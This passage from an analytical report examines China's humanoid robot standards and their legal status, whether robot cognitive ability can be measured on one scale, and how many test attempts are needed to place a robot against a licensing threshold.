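The retest is the part of the standard most relevant to licensing. If a humanoid in a care home gets a new hand, the hand may grip harder or respond more slowly than the old one, so the original test results may no longer apply. Under the standard, the repairer would have to test the robot before it went back to work. The reports don't explain what this test covers or what counts as a pass. They mention it only for key parts, not for software updates, which can change a robot's abilities far more than a new hand does.

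By early June, more than 100 companies had registered over 28,000 robots of some 200 models, Xinhua reported. Unitree had connected all its machines. Chinese firms shipped about 17,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Economic Information Daily, though MERICS puts the figure at 12,800. They made over 40,000 more in the first half of 2026, according to Pogled.info's *Китай предлага задължителен етичен стандарт за хуманоидните роботи* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. On these figures, the register held roughly half of recent production, but the comparison is crude because some of those robots went abroad and others left the factory after the count.

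### China Robot certification

China Robot (CR) certification is an older scheme for many kinds of robots. Several government bodies, including MIIT and the national certification authority, launched it in 2016. It is voluntary and covers electrical and mechanical safety, the safe behaviour of control systems, and protection against hackers, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *国产机器人拿到全球 “安全通行证”* (2026).

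A robot does not need to be intelligent to get a CR certificate. Zheng (2026) reports in *ABB 1st MNC to pursue, secure full CR portfolio certification in China* that industrial arms made by ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering company, have passed. AgiBot's A2 was the first humanoid to receive a CR certificate.

There is some evidence that CR certification also covers intelligence. AgiBot's newer A3 got a high rating on "intelligence-related indicators" when it received Chinese and European certificates in August 2026, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *智元远征A3斩获全球权威认证，中国人形机器人整机安全再上新台阶* (2026). The article is largely promotional and doesn't name the indicators or the certifier that gave the rating, and it appeared three months before MIIT's scale took effect. A CR certificate is still mainly evidence of safety and quality, and nothing connects it to an official L0 to L5 grade.

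### Which rules are compulsory?

Under China's Standardization Law, only national standards can normally be mandatory. Industry standards like MIIT's are recommended, meaning the state encourages firms to follow them but does not require it. The T in SJ/T and in GB/T, the prefix for recommended national standards, stands for *tuijian*, or "recommended". The T in T/CIE stands for *tuanti*, or "group", and marks a standard that an association has written for voluntary use.

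A second item from the investor feed CFi.CN, *人形机器人行标落地 评级检测与关节部件率先受益* (2026), also wrongly described the five November standards as mandatory. It correctly described the six national standards as recommended, as did RFID World's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026). The writer may have assumed the November standards were mandatory because they took effect on the day MIIT published them.

Sources differ on whether the identity code is mandatory. Xinhua reported a strict "no code, no market access" rule, and the Beijing Municipal Government described the code as mandatory, but Economic Information Daily wrote that the standard offers "reference guidance" to makers, sellers, users and regulators. None of the three names a law behind the rule or a penalty for breaking it.

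Later events suggest that the code was not yet legally required to sell a robot. In August 2026, three months after the launch, MIIT was still proposing in its draft guideline to standardise unique identifiers and coding rules for humanoids, Xinhua reported. In December, officials proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would give every humanoid a tamper-proof identification number. The standard was intended partly to fill a gap in the mandatory national standards for these robots, according to Pogled.info.

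The word "must" in the lifecycle standard most likely binds only companies that have joined the scheme. A company that stayed out would probably break no law, but officials could make business difficult for it. Cities including Beijing, Wuhan and Chengdu have agreed to promote the system, and a local government could ask for a code before it buys or subsidises a robot.

The table gives the most likely legal position of each measure.

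| Measure | Responsible body | In effect | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| T/CIE 298-2025 grades | Chinese Institute of Electronics | 2025 | Voluntary |
| SJ/T 12355—2026 grades | MIIT | 16 November 2026 | Recommended |
| Six national standards | Market regulator | 1 April 2027 | Recommended |
| Identity code and register | MIIT's standards committee | May 2026 | Reported as compulsory, but probably voluntary so far |
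| CR certification | State-backed certification scheme | 2016 | Voluntary |
| Ethics guidelines for intelligent robots | Science ministry | Issued 30 November 2026 | Guidance, with no reported penalty |
| Ethics standard for humanoids | Still a proposal | Not yet | Would be mandatory |
| Export licences for some legged robots | Commerce ministry and customs | 29 December 2026 | Compulsory |

Under the science ministry's guidelines, developers should clearly label intelligent robots as robots and let people interrupt or take over their operation. Developers of robots for children, elderly people and people with disabilities should also prevent emotional manipulation and over-reliance. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) doesn't mention an intelligence level at which these expectations begin to apply.

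The export rule is the only entry in the table that requires a licence. Exporters will need permission to send certain types of legged robots abroad, along with some joints, software and technology. The commerce ministry cited possible military uses, including reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Pogled.info. The reported criteria are the type of product and its potential use, so a robot's L grade does not appear to matter.

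Robot makers may need test results to get public funding even where they don't need them to get permission. Beijing offers up to 500,000 yuan towards the first real-world use of a new robot. To qualify, the maker needs a report from an accredited laboratory that covers the figures for that product in the city's catalogue, according to *机器人创新产品首试首用奖励申报说明*, an application guide from Beijing's economy and information technology bureau. The guide does not refer to a general intelligence grade.

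Buyers could still give the grades some legal force through contracts. If a hospital orders a humanoid graded L3 under SJ/T 12355—2026 and receives an L2, it may have a claim against the seller for breach of contract. But the seller would not have broken a licensing law, and another customer could buy the same robot legally.

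## Can cognitive ability be measured on a single scale?

A single scale works fairly well for language models. A model that beats its rivals on one test usually beats them on others, so one number captures much of the difference between models. Robots may not follow this pattern, because their abilities depend on their bodies as well as their software. Nobody seems to have put enough robots through the same tests to find out. An average score is also a problem for a licensing law, because it can hide a strength that makes a robot dangerous or a weakness that makes it unfit for its job.

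### The general factor

The idea of a single scale comes from tests on people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a general ability, *g*, influenced all the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI.

Researchers usually test this with factor analysis. They start with a table with a row for each person (or AI model) and a column for each test, and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no such pattern. The researchers then look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations. If one factor explains most of them, a single number can summarize each person's or model's scores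 with little loss of information.

Principal component analysis is a close relative. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between rows as possible. If $K$ tests, all put on a common scale, correlate with one another at the same positive value $r$, this first component captures the following share of the variation:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

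When each pair of four tests has a correlation of 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5 percent of the total variance in scores. With no correlation, it still explains 25 percent, since each test makes up a quarter of the total. The percentage means little unless the reader also knows how many tests were used.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in AI. They started with results for 3,862 language models, removed near-copies and discontinued models, leaving 591, and chose 12 tests of reasoning, reading, maths and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. They had expected four narrower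 abilities beneath the general one but found only one narrower ability, a blend of reading and knowledge.

Newer data show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. A model's rank on one kind of task is therefore a decent guide to its rank on another.

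A single scale would be convenient for a regulator. Nobody can test a household robot on everything its owner might ask for, but a short test would be enough if its results predicted how the robot would do on other tasks. Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 how to make such predictions for language models, using what they called observational scaling laws. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that Ruan and colleagues reduced a collection of benchmark scores to a few components and used those instead of size to predict how a model would do on a new task.

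### Ability, age or size?

Scores can rise together without any common ability behind them. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading scores because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Similarly, Krakauer points out that early language models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which raises the correlations between scores in any table that covers several years. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures.

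Krakauer reduced the effect of age by comparing models from the same period on four benchmarks. The first component captured 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released since September 2024. Many of these later models work through a problem step by step before they answer, which seems to help them more with hard maths than with recalling facts. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to confirm a change. If the change is real, the general factor weakened once developers found ways to improve particular skills.

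Size may also explain the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for size. In Kearns's statistical model, size affects several abilities, which in turn affect benchmark scores. When size was included in this way, the dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the approach based on scaling laws.

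Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three found earlier by Burnell and colleagues: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured only about half of the variation. A weaker second component distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at doing tasks on a computer but less good at vision and advanced maths.

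Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world.

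The difference matters a lot to a licensing authority. In the deep world, a robot that plans well in the test will probably plan well in a kitchen no tester has seen. In the contingent world, its maker may have improved only the kind of planning the test covers, so the score is weak evidence about anything else.

### Putting different tests on one scale

An average of raw scores ignores how hard each test was. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gets around this by separating the difficulty of a task from the ability of whoever attempts it. The chance of success is

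$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope $a$ sets how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent.

Suppose two makers each test a robot, and every task has a slope of 0.1. The first maker chooses easy tasks with a difficulty of 50, and its robot succeeds 73 percent of the time. The second chooses hard tasks with a difficulty of 70, and its robot succeeds only 27 percent of the time. According to the formula, both robots have an ability of 60:

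$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1(60-50)}} \approx 0.73, \qquad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1(60-70)}} \approx 0.27$$

An authority that compared raw success rates would judge the first robot far more able. A maker could stay below the trigger threshold by picking harder tasks.

Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so statisticians estimate them together with the abilities and slopes. They start with a guess for each value, compare the scores that the formula predicts with the real ones, and adjust the guesses until the two match as closely as possible. This works only if enough test-takers have done more than one of the tests. If one maker's robots only fold towels and another's only climb stairs, no calculation can show whether folding is harder than climbing.

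The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions the same, because only the gap between $\theta$ and $b$ affects them. Doubling every ability and difficulty also leaves them the same if the slopes are halved. Someone therefore has to fix the scale by choosing two reference points, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

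### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method uses the formula above to predict a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its chance of success on one question. The current version has two reference points, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Every other model gets an estimate with a range of uncertainty.

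A benchmark's slope strongly affects how well it distinguishes between models. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale. When a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better for comparing models near that level. It is nearly useless for comparing much weaker or much stronger models, which all score close to 0 or 100 percent.

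Ho and colleagues found that, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index's predictions accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model's abilities, but they assumed it could for simplicity, to see whether the results would be useful.

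The index would be awkward to use for legal thresholds, which it was not made to set. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its absolute values mean nothing by themselves and are useful only for comparing models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie the result to anything outside them, but that this makes the index harder to interpret. If robots needed a licence at 150, for example, the government could justify that number only by saying that GPT-5 scores 150.

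A highly specialised model may also get a low value even though it is very capable in its own field. On a robot version of the index, an excellent surgical robot that could do nothing else might rank below a mediocre household robot.

Epoch calculates all models' values together, so new results from other models can slightly shift a model's value even when the model itself hasn't changed. Under the imagined statute, a robot could go from 59.8 to 60.1 and need a licence because a competitor's robot took a test. Lawmakers could prevent this by freezing the list of tests and their difficulties for a few years, but by the end of that time many robots might score close to 100 percent on every test.

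### Why grades cannot be averaged

China's L0 to L5 grades form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without showing how far apart they are. An L3 robot ranks above an L2 robot, but the gap between them could be much smaller than the gap between L1 and L2.

An average of grades is arbitrary because it depends on how testers convert the grades to numbers. A delivery robot might have L4 perception and L1 execution, while a kitchen robot has L2 in both. If testers convert the grades to the numbers 0 to 5, the delivery robot averages 2.5 and the kitchen robot averages 2. If they instead decide that the largest gain in ability comes between L1 and L2, they might give L1 a value of 1, L2 a value of 5 and L4 a value of 7. The delivery robot then averages 4 and the kitchen robot averages 5. Both conversions keep the grades in the right order, but they rank the two robots differently.

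For this reason, *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft scheme for certifying care robots task by task, rules out adding or averaging grades. It cites a 1946 paper by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, and allows arithmetic only with physical quantities such as force, distance and time.

Scores from 0 to 100 may just be grades written as numbers. If an examiner awards 70 points for "good" perception and 80 for "very good", the ten-point difference is as arbitrary as the step from L2 to L3. A success rate is at least a real quantity, since a robot that succeeds 80 times out of 100 has twice as many successes as one that succeeds 40 times. But equal gains in success rate do not have equal value. An average counts an improvement from 98 to 99 percent and one from 50 to 51 percent as one point each, although the first halves a robot's failures and the second cuts them by only 2 percent.

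Item response theory spaces the scores more carefully. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But the spacing depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Assuming a different curve would probably change the gaps between models but leave their ranking much the same.

This matters less for a threshold on one ability than for an average of several. An official deciding whether a robot's planning is above or below a fixed level needs only a scale that ranks robots in the right order. An average lets ten points of planning offset ten points of execution, so the gaps between scores must also be right on both scales.

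### From language models to robots

The evidence for a general factor comes from language models, mostly on tests with written questions and answers. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests covered spatial ability, such as rotating an object in the mind. They warned that this narrow selection might have exaggerated the general factor, and declined to call the factor general intelligence. *Frontier Lag* (2026) sorts the benchmarks behind the Epoch index into five groups, none of which is about handling physical objects: coding, maths, agentic tasks (jobs with many steps that a model carries out by itself), knowledge and writing.

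A robot's abilities also depend on both software and hardware, which need not improve together. Better software can raise its planning score overnight without changing the motors and fingers that partly determine its grip. The three invented robots in the first section rank in opposite orders on planning and execution, with the welding arm worst at planning and best at execution, and the desktop companion the reverse.

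These scores are invented, but a real market with many factory arms and many talking companions could easily show the same pattern, with a high score on one ability predicting a low score on the other. Among humanoids alone, the correlation might well be positive, because rich companies can afford both good software and good hands. Whether a general factor appears among robots could therefore depend on which machines the law covers.

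Some evidence on physical safety comes from ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Its three parts test whether a model recognises how badly a situation could injure someone, respects the limits of a particular robot body, such as a maximum force or reach, and notices danger as it develops in a video. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, report that every major model broke the constraints at least 30 percent of the time when it had to consider the body's limits, physics and images together. These models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150 on Epoch's scale.

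The models did better with text than with video and actions, and none of them reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific body. Smaller models that can run on a robot did worse than large ones in the cloud. This last result fits a general factor, since the larger models did better here too. But a licence depends on whether a model performs well enough, and a general factor only shows how models compare with each other. The top-ranked model can still exceed a force limit too often for use in a care home.

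These figures need some caution because Eide and Holt work for Wybe Labs, which proposes its own certification scheme for robots, and their paper had not been peer reviewed. The three models they name date from 2025. Google DeepMind has since released a newer version of the test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. Eide and Holt give no scores from it, so their paper does not show how much newer models have improved.

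### Profiles and learning speed

One alternative to a single number is an ability profile, which scores each ability separately. Hendrycks and colleagues used such a profile in 2025, when they proposed defining artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. According to Krakauer, they based the definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. That theory has a general factor at the top and about 16 broad abilities beneath it, including reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing.

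The word "versatility" in the definition is important because an average score can hide a serious weakness. An AI with an enormous store of knowledge and almost no memory of what happened a minute ago might still have a respectable average. A robot with that weakness could put a pan on the stove and forget it.

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more basic objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). As Krakauer summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Suppose two robots each fold 90 percent of towels correctly, but one needed 10,000 demonstrations to learn and the other needed 20. They would get the same score on a folding test, but the second would be much more intelligent by Chollet's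 definition.

Learning speed doesn't matter to a care home that buys a robot to fold towels. It becomes important if the robot keeps learning after the sale, because a fast learner may soon do things that no tester has seen it do. Learning speed might then be a better trigger for licensing than skill, but it is harder to measure. The tester needs tasks that are new to the robot, and so has to know what the maker trained it on, which the maker may prefer to keep secret.

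### Two robots, one average

Two more invented robots show what an average does to an uneven profile under the imagined statute, with its threshold of 60.

| Robot | Perception | Planning | Physical execution | Interaction | Average | Licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 30 | 36 | 59 | No |
| B | 62 | 60 | 61 | 61 | 61 | Yes |

Robot A sees and plans much better than Robot B, but it is clumsy and bad at dealing with people. It seems more likely than Robot B to attempt something its maker never thought of and hurt someone in the process, yet only Robot B needs a licence. Their averages are close enough that measurement error could reverse their order, but perfect measurement would not make the result more sensible.

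Now suppose lawmakers decide that planning should count twice:

$$C_A = \frac{90 + 2 \times 80 + 30 + 36}{5} = 63.2, \qquad C_B = \frac{62 + 2 \times 60 + 61 + 61}{5} = 60.8$$

Both robots need a licence, and Robot A now ranks above Robot B, although neither machine has changed. A committee could get the same result without discussing weights, just by replacing "planning" with "route planning" and "task planning", if each robot scored the same on both. Ho and colleagues write that their own method has this flaw, since splitting a benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight.

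Equal weights also reflect a judgment about how much each ability matters. They count ten points for conversation the same as ten points for planning, which few people would defend.

Lawmakers could use factor analysis or item response theory to base the weights on test data, but these methods favour tests that correlate with the others or separate the robots well, and neither property has much to do with danger. If nearly every robot on the market noticed people in its path equally well, a test of that ability would hardly separate them and could get almost no weight, even though lives depend on the ability.

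Item response theory also cannot fit both robots' results by giving each robot a single ability score, $\theta$. In its formula, the robot with the higher $\theta$ has a higher expected score on every test, as long as the slopes are positive. Robot A is ahead on two abilities and behind on the other two, so the formula will rank the pair wrongly on half of the tests, whichever robot gets the higher $\theta$.

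### Strengths for the trigger, weaknesses for the pass mark

A trigger threshold should depend on a robot's most dangerous ability, because it is meant to identify robots that could do serious harm in ways nobody foresaw. Robot A's poor conversation does not reduce its ability to improvise. A pass mark is meant to show whether a robot can do its job safely, so it should depend on the weakest ability that the job requires. A care robot that drops patients is unsafe even if its eyesight is sharp. Eide and Holt apply this second principle in their care-robot scheme, where a robot loses its certificate if it fails on a single critical ability.

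The two rules can be written as

$$\text{licence required if } \max_{i \in D} S_i \geq 60, \qquad \text{licence granted if } \min_{i \in N} S_i \geq 50$$

where $D$ is the list of dangerous abilities and $N$ is the list of necessary ones. Suppose lawmakers put only planning on the first list and all four abilities on the second. A third robot, C, scores 60 for planning and 50 for everything else.

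| Robot | Average | Planning | Weakest score | Needs a licence? | Gets one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 80 | 30 | Yes | No |
| B | 61 | 60 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 52.5 | 60 | 50 | Yes | Yes |

Robot C qualifies with an average of 52.5, and Robot A fails with an average of 59. No pass mark on the average could produce this result, because any mark low enough for Robot C to pass would also let Robot A pass. Different weights could classify these three robots correctly but would misclassify others.

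Penalising uneven scores does not solve the problem. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which leaves Robot B at 61 but lowers Robot A from 59 to about 53. This works better for a pass mark, because Robot A's clumsiness now lowers its score more, but worse for a trigger, because Robot A is now even further from needing a licence.

Even with separate rules, lawmakers would still find it hard to write the first list. If it includes only planning, the desktop companion still needs a licence. If they add execution, the welding arm needs one too. They could require a licence only when both scores reach 50, but that would exempt Robot A as well as the companion and the welding arm.

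A low execution score makes it hard to distinguish the companion, which scores badly because it is weak, from Robot A, which may score badly because it is strong and clumsy. An exemption for robots below a certain weight and force would separate the two, and an inspector could check both limits with scales and a force gauge.

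## How would a test place a robot above or below the threshold?

Testers would have a robot attempt a fixed set of tasks many times, score every attempt, and apply a rule to decide from the scores whether the robot is above or below the threshold. Chance alone can put a robot on the wrong side. If the threshold were 60 percent, a robot that truly succeeds in 62 percent of its attempts would score below it in about 30 percent of tests with 100 attempts. The choice of tasks and equipment can change the result far more than chance does. American courts have faced a similar problem in death-penalty cases, where a few IQ points can help decide whether a state may execute someone.

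### The machine under test

Testers have to record the robot's body, the model that controls it, the computer that runs the model, the network connection, and any extra tools used in the test, such as a stored map or a separate program that finds objects. If any of these changes, the old score may no longer apply.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, tested eight AI systems in September and October 2026 on four kinds of real robot: a cheap single arm called the SO-101, a Franka research arm, a two-armed robot and Unitree's G1 humanoid. The team fixed the camera views and joint commands for each kind of robot so that every system used the same equipment. The systems ran either on a laptop beside the robot or on a remote server, and the team measured the delays to check that both arrangements were fast enough. A licensing test would need the same check, because a robot that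 passes on a laboratory's network may respond more slowly on a home connection.

Five of the eight systems were vision-language-action models, and three were general-purpose models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). In 901 comparisons on the same task, the general-purpose model got further 394 times, the vision-language-action model 265 times, and they tied 242 times. An owner might therefore change a robot's score considerably by connecting it to a rented model that the robot's maker had never tried.

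The team also tested the five vision-language-action models after training each on 100 demonstrations per task. Each body had its own five tasks, and each model attempted every task 25 times. The table covers two of the bodies and shows the share of attempts that fully succeeded.

| Model | SO-101 arm | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% |
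| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% |

GR00T would be above a 60 percent limit on one arm and below it on the other. This could be due to the arms or to the tasks, which also differed. On the humanoid, none of the models completed any task.

It can be hard to tell whether a robot's software or its body caused a failure. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 tasks on real robots, partly addresses this by having expert human operators, each with more than 1,500 hours of practice, steer the robots through the same tasks. If an expert can't pick up a coin with the same gripper either, the robot's failure is weak evidence about its planning. A law about cognitive ability would benefit from such a comparison, although steering a robot through cameras is harder than using one's own hands.

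Lawmakers would also have to decide how much practice the robot gets before the test. Nguyen and colleagues trained systems on demonstrations recorded at the test site, with the same robot and surroundings. π0.5 then succeeded in 93.6 percent of attempts on the two-armed robot. When the team gave the eight systems everyday tasks without special training, none succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any category of task. The tasks were different, so the gap does not measure the effect of practice alone. But a robot that learns from its owner could plausibly score far below 60 in the shop and far above it a month later. For the trigger threshold, it seems better to test the robot after a standard amount of practice, because the purpose is to find out what the machine could do. For the pass mark, testers should use the robot as the customer will receive it.

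### Tasks and scores

A usable test must define each chore in detail. For each trained task, Nguyen and colleagues wrote a card that gave the instruction, the objects, the starting arrangement, the time limit and what counted as success. They allowed the objects' positions to vary a little between attempts. Without some variation, a robot could get full marks by repeating one memorised movement.

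Some researchers prefer to let local testers invent the tasks. In *RoboArena* (2025), testers ran two unnamed control systems, one after the other, on a task of their own choice and recorded which did better. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven systems, which the developers found more accurate than the ranking from a conventional central test. This method works well for finding the best robot, but a licensing authority has to decide whether each robot is above or below a fixed threshold.

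Nguyen and colleagues used similar comparisons for their everyday tasks but also recorded whether each robot succeeded. They started from a human rating of each task's difficulty between 1 and 10, then estimated ability and difficulty together. For this they used a simpler version of the item response formula in which every task has the same slope. Robots completed 30.7 percent of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4 percent of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10.

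Testers also have to choose between counting only complete successes and giving credit for partial ones. When MolmoAct2 had to close a laptop with the Franka arm, it nearly shut the lid in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only seven. Its success rate was therefore 28 percent, but its average progress score was 80. Across all five Franka tasks, it scored 54.4 for success and 78.2 for progress. Under the imagined statute, the robot would need a licence if lawmakers counted progress, but not if they counted only complete successes.

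Partial credit can also give very different performances the same score. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an entry in the BEHAVIOR challenge, the simulated household contest mentioned earlier. The robot received a progress score of 0.700 for both spraying fruit trees and tidying a bathroom, although it fully succeeded seven times in ten at spraying and only twice in ten at tidying.

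A trigger threshold could reasonably use partial credit, since a robot that nearly closes a laptop has clearly understood the job. A pass mark should require complete success at the steps that protect people, because a care robot that lifts a patient correctly but lets go just above the wheelchair would earn most of the credit and could still injure the patient.

Nguyen and colleagues let testers end an attempt if the robot might damage itself or its surroundings, and they scored such attempts as zero. They stopped GR00T after nine attempts at a microwave task on the two-armed robot, and LingBot after a single attempt at a drawer. Under the imagined statute, these zeros would move a robot closer to an exemption because it had risked causing damage, although they are sensible scores in a contest. Testers should record safety stops separately and not let them lower a score that decides whether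 a robot needs a licence.

### What robots achieve now

Current results vary so much by type of test that it would be hard to say how capable robots are in general. *RoboDojo* used ten attempts per task, or 180 for each system, on three kinds of real robot. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes another large programme of real-robot tests, run by researchers at the robotics company Dexmal and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The table compares three others.

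| Benchmark | Setting | Number of attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboArena* | Real robot arms | More than 600 paired comparisons | A ranking of seven systems |
| *RoboColosseum*, everyday tasks | Real robots at 124 sites | 5,699 paired comparisons | At most 13% success in any category |
| *RoboColosseum*, trained tasks | Real robots, five tasks per body | 25 per task for each model | 93.6% for π0.5 on the two-armed robot |
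| BEHAVIOR 2026, the 50 tasks from 2025 | Simulation | 10 per task | 41.4% for one entry, as reported by its developers |

A limit of 60 percent would exempt every system in the second row but cover π0.5 in the third. Neither result is wrong, because the tasks differ and the imagined statute doesn't specify which to use.

A computer can reset a simulated kitchen instantly and run thousands of attempts without breaking anything. But a simulated cup may slide, bend or reflect light differently from a real one, and a real camera may be slightly out of place. Nguyen and colleagues give these as reasons for checking results on physical robots. Comparing the 41.4 percent in BEHAVIOR with the 13 percent in *RoboColosseum* doesn't measure the gap between simulated and real performance, because the robots, tasks and scoring rules all differed.

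Testers would have to run the same robot through the same tasks in simulation and in the real world to measure the gap between its scores. If the simulation ranked robots correctly but scored all of them 15 points too high, researchers could still use it to choose the best one, but a licensing authority that relied on it would put many of them on the wrong side of the threshold. Simulation seems most useful for finding situations in which a robot might fail, which testers can then try with the real machine.

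### How many attempts?

Suppose for simplicity that a robot's score is the percentage of attempts it completes, and that the limit is 60 percent. If the robot's true success rate is $p$ and the $n$ attempts are independent of one another, the standard error, or typical distance between its score and its true rate, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a robot's true success rate is 62 percent and the test has 100 attempts, the standard error is 4.9 points. That is more than twice the 2-point gap between the robot's true rate and the 60 percent limit, so the robot scores below the limit in about three tests out of ten.

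MolmoAct2 succeeded in 59.2 percent of 125 attempts on the SO-101 arm, with a standard error of 4.0 points, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 51 to 67 percent. The robot scored below 60 percent, but its true success rate on those tasks could easily be above 60.

Testers can work out in advance how many attempts they need. They first choose how often they are willing to make each kind of mistake. A common choice is a 5 percent chance of wrongly placing a robot above the line when its true rate is exactly 60 percent, and an 80 percent chance of correctly detecting a robot whose true rate is $p_1$. Then

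$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - 0.6}\right)^2$$

| True success rate | Attempts needed | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33 | 3 hours |
| 70% | 140 | 12 hours |
| 65% | 580 | 49 hours |
| 62% | 3,700 | About 300 hours |

A robot half as far from the threshold takes roughly four times as many attempts to classify. An authority could therefore classify most robots cheaply and would spend most of its money on the few near the threshold. It could start with 100 attempts and add more only if the result was unclear. It would have to set this procedure beforehand and use slightly stricter limits for calling a result clear, because each extra look at the results makes a wrong classification by chance more likely.

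Averaging the scores for four abilities would improve precision. With 100 attempts per ability, the average would be about as precise as a single score from 400 attempts. But the problems with letting one ability offset another would remain.

More attempts don't help much if the tasks are badly chosen. On the Franka arm, LingBot opened a drawer in all 25 attempts and failed to put a marker in a holder in all 25. In a test with five equally weighted tasks, replacing one that a robot always fails with one it always completes raises its score by 20 points. Repeating the marker task another thousand times would not show how much the score depends on the choice of tasks. Attempts in the same kitchen may also fail for the same reason, such as glare from one window, so 100 attempts in one room can provide less information than 100 spread over many rooms.

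Some published results rest on so few trials that individual tasks are hard to compare. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-place entry in the BEHAVIOR challenge, reports success rates of 40, 10 and 40 percent for cooking cabbage in three rounds of validation. The developers may have changed the controller between rounds, but chance could also explain the pattern if each round had ten attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 30 percent would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 percent of the time, and at least four times about 35 percent of the time.

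### A test with no failures

A perfect result is less reassuring than it looks. If a robot's true failure rate is $q$, its chance of getting through $n$ independent attempts without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect test:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under a statistical rule called the rule of three, if a robot completes 100 attempts without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 3 percent of the time.

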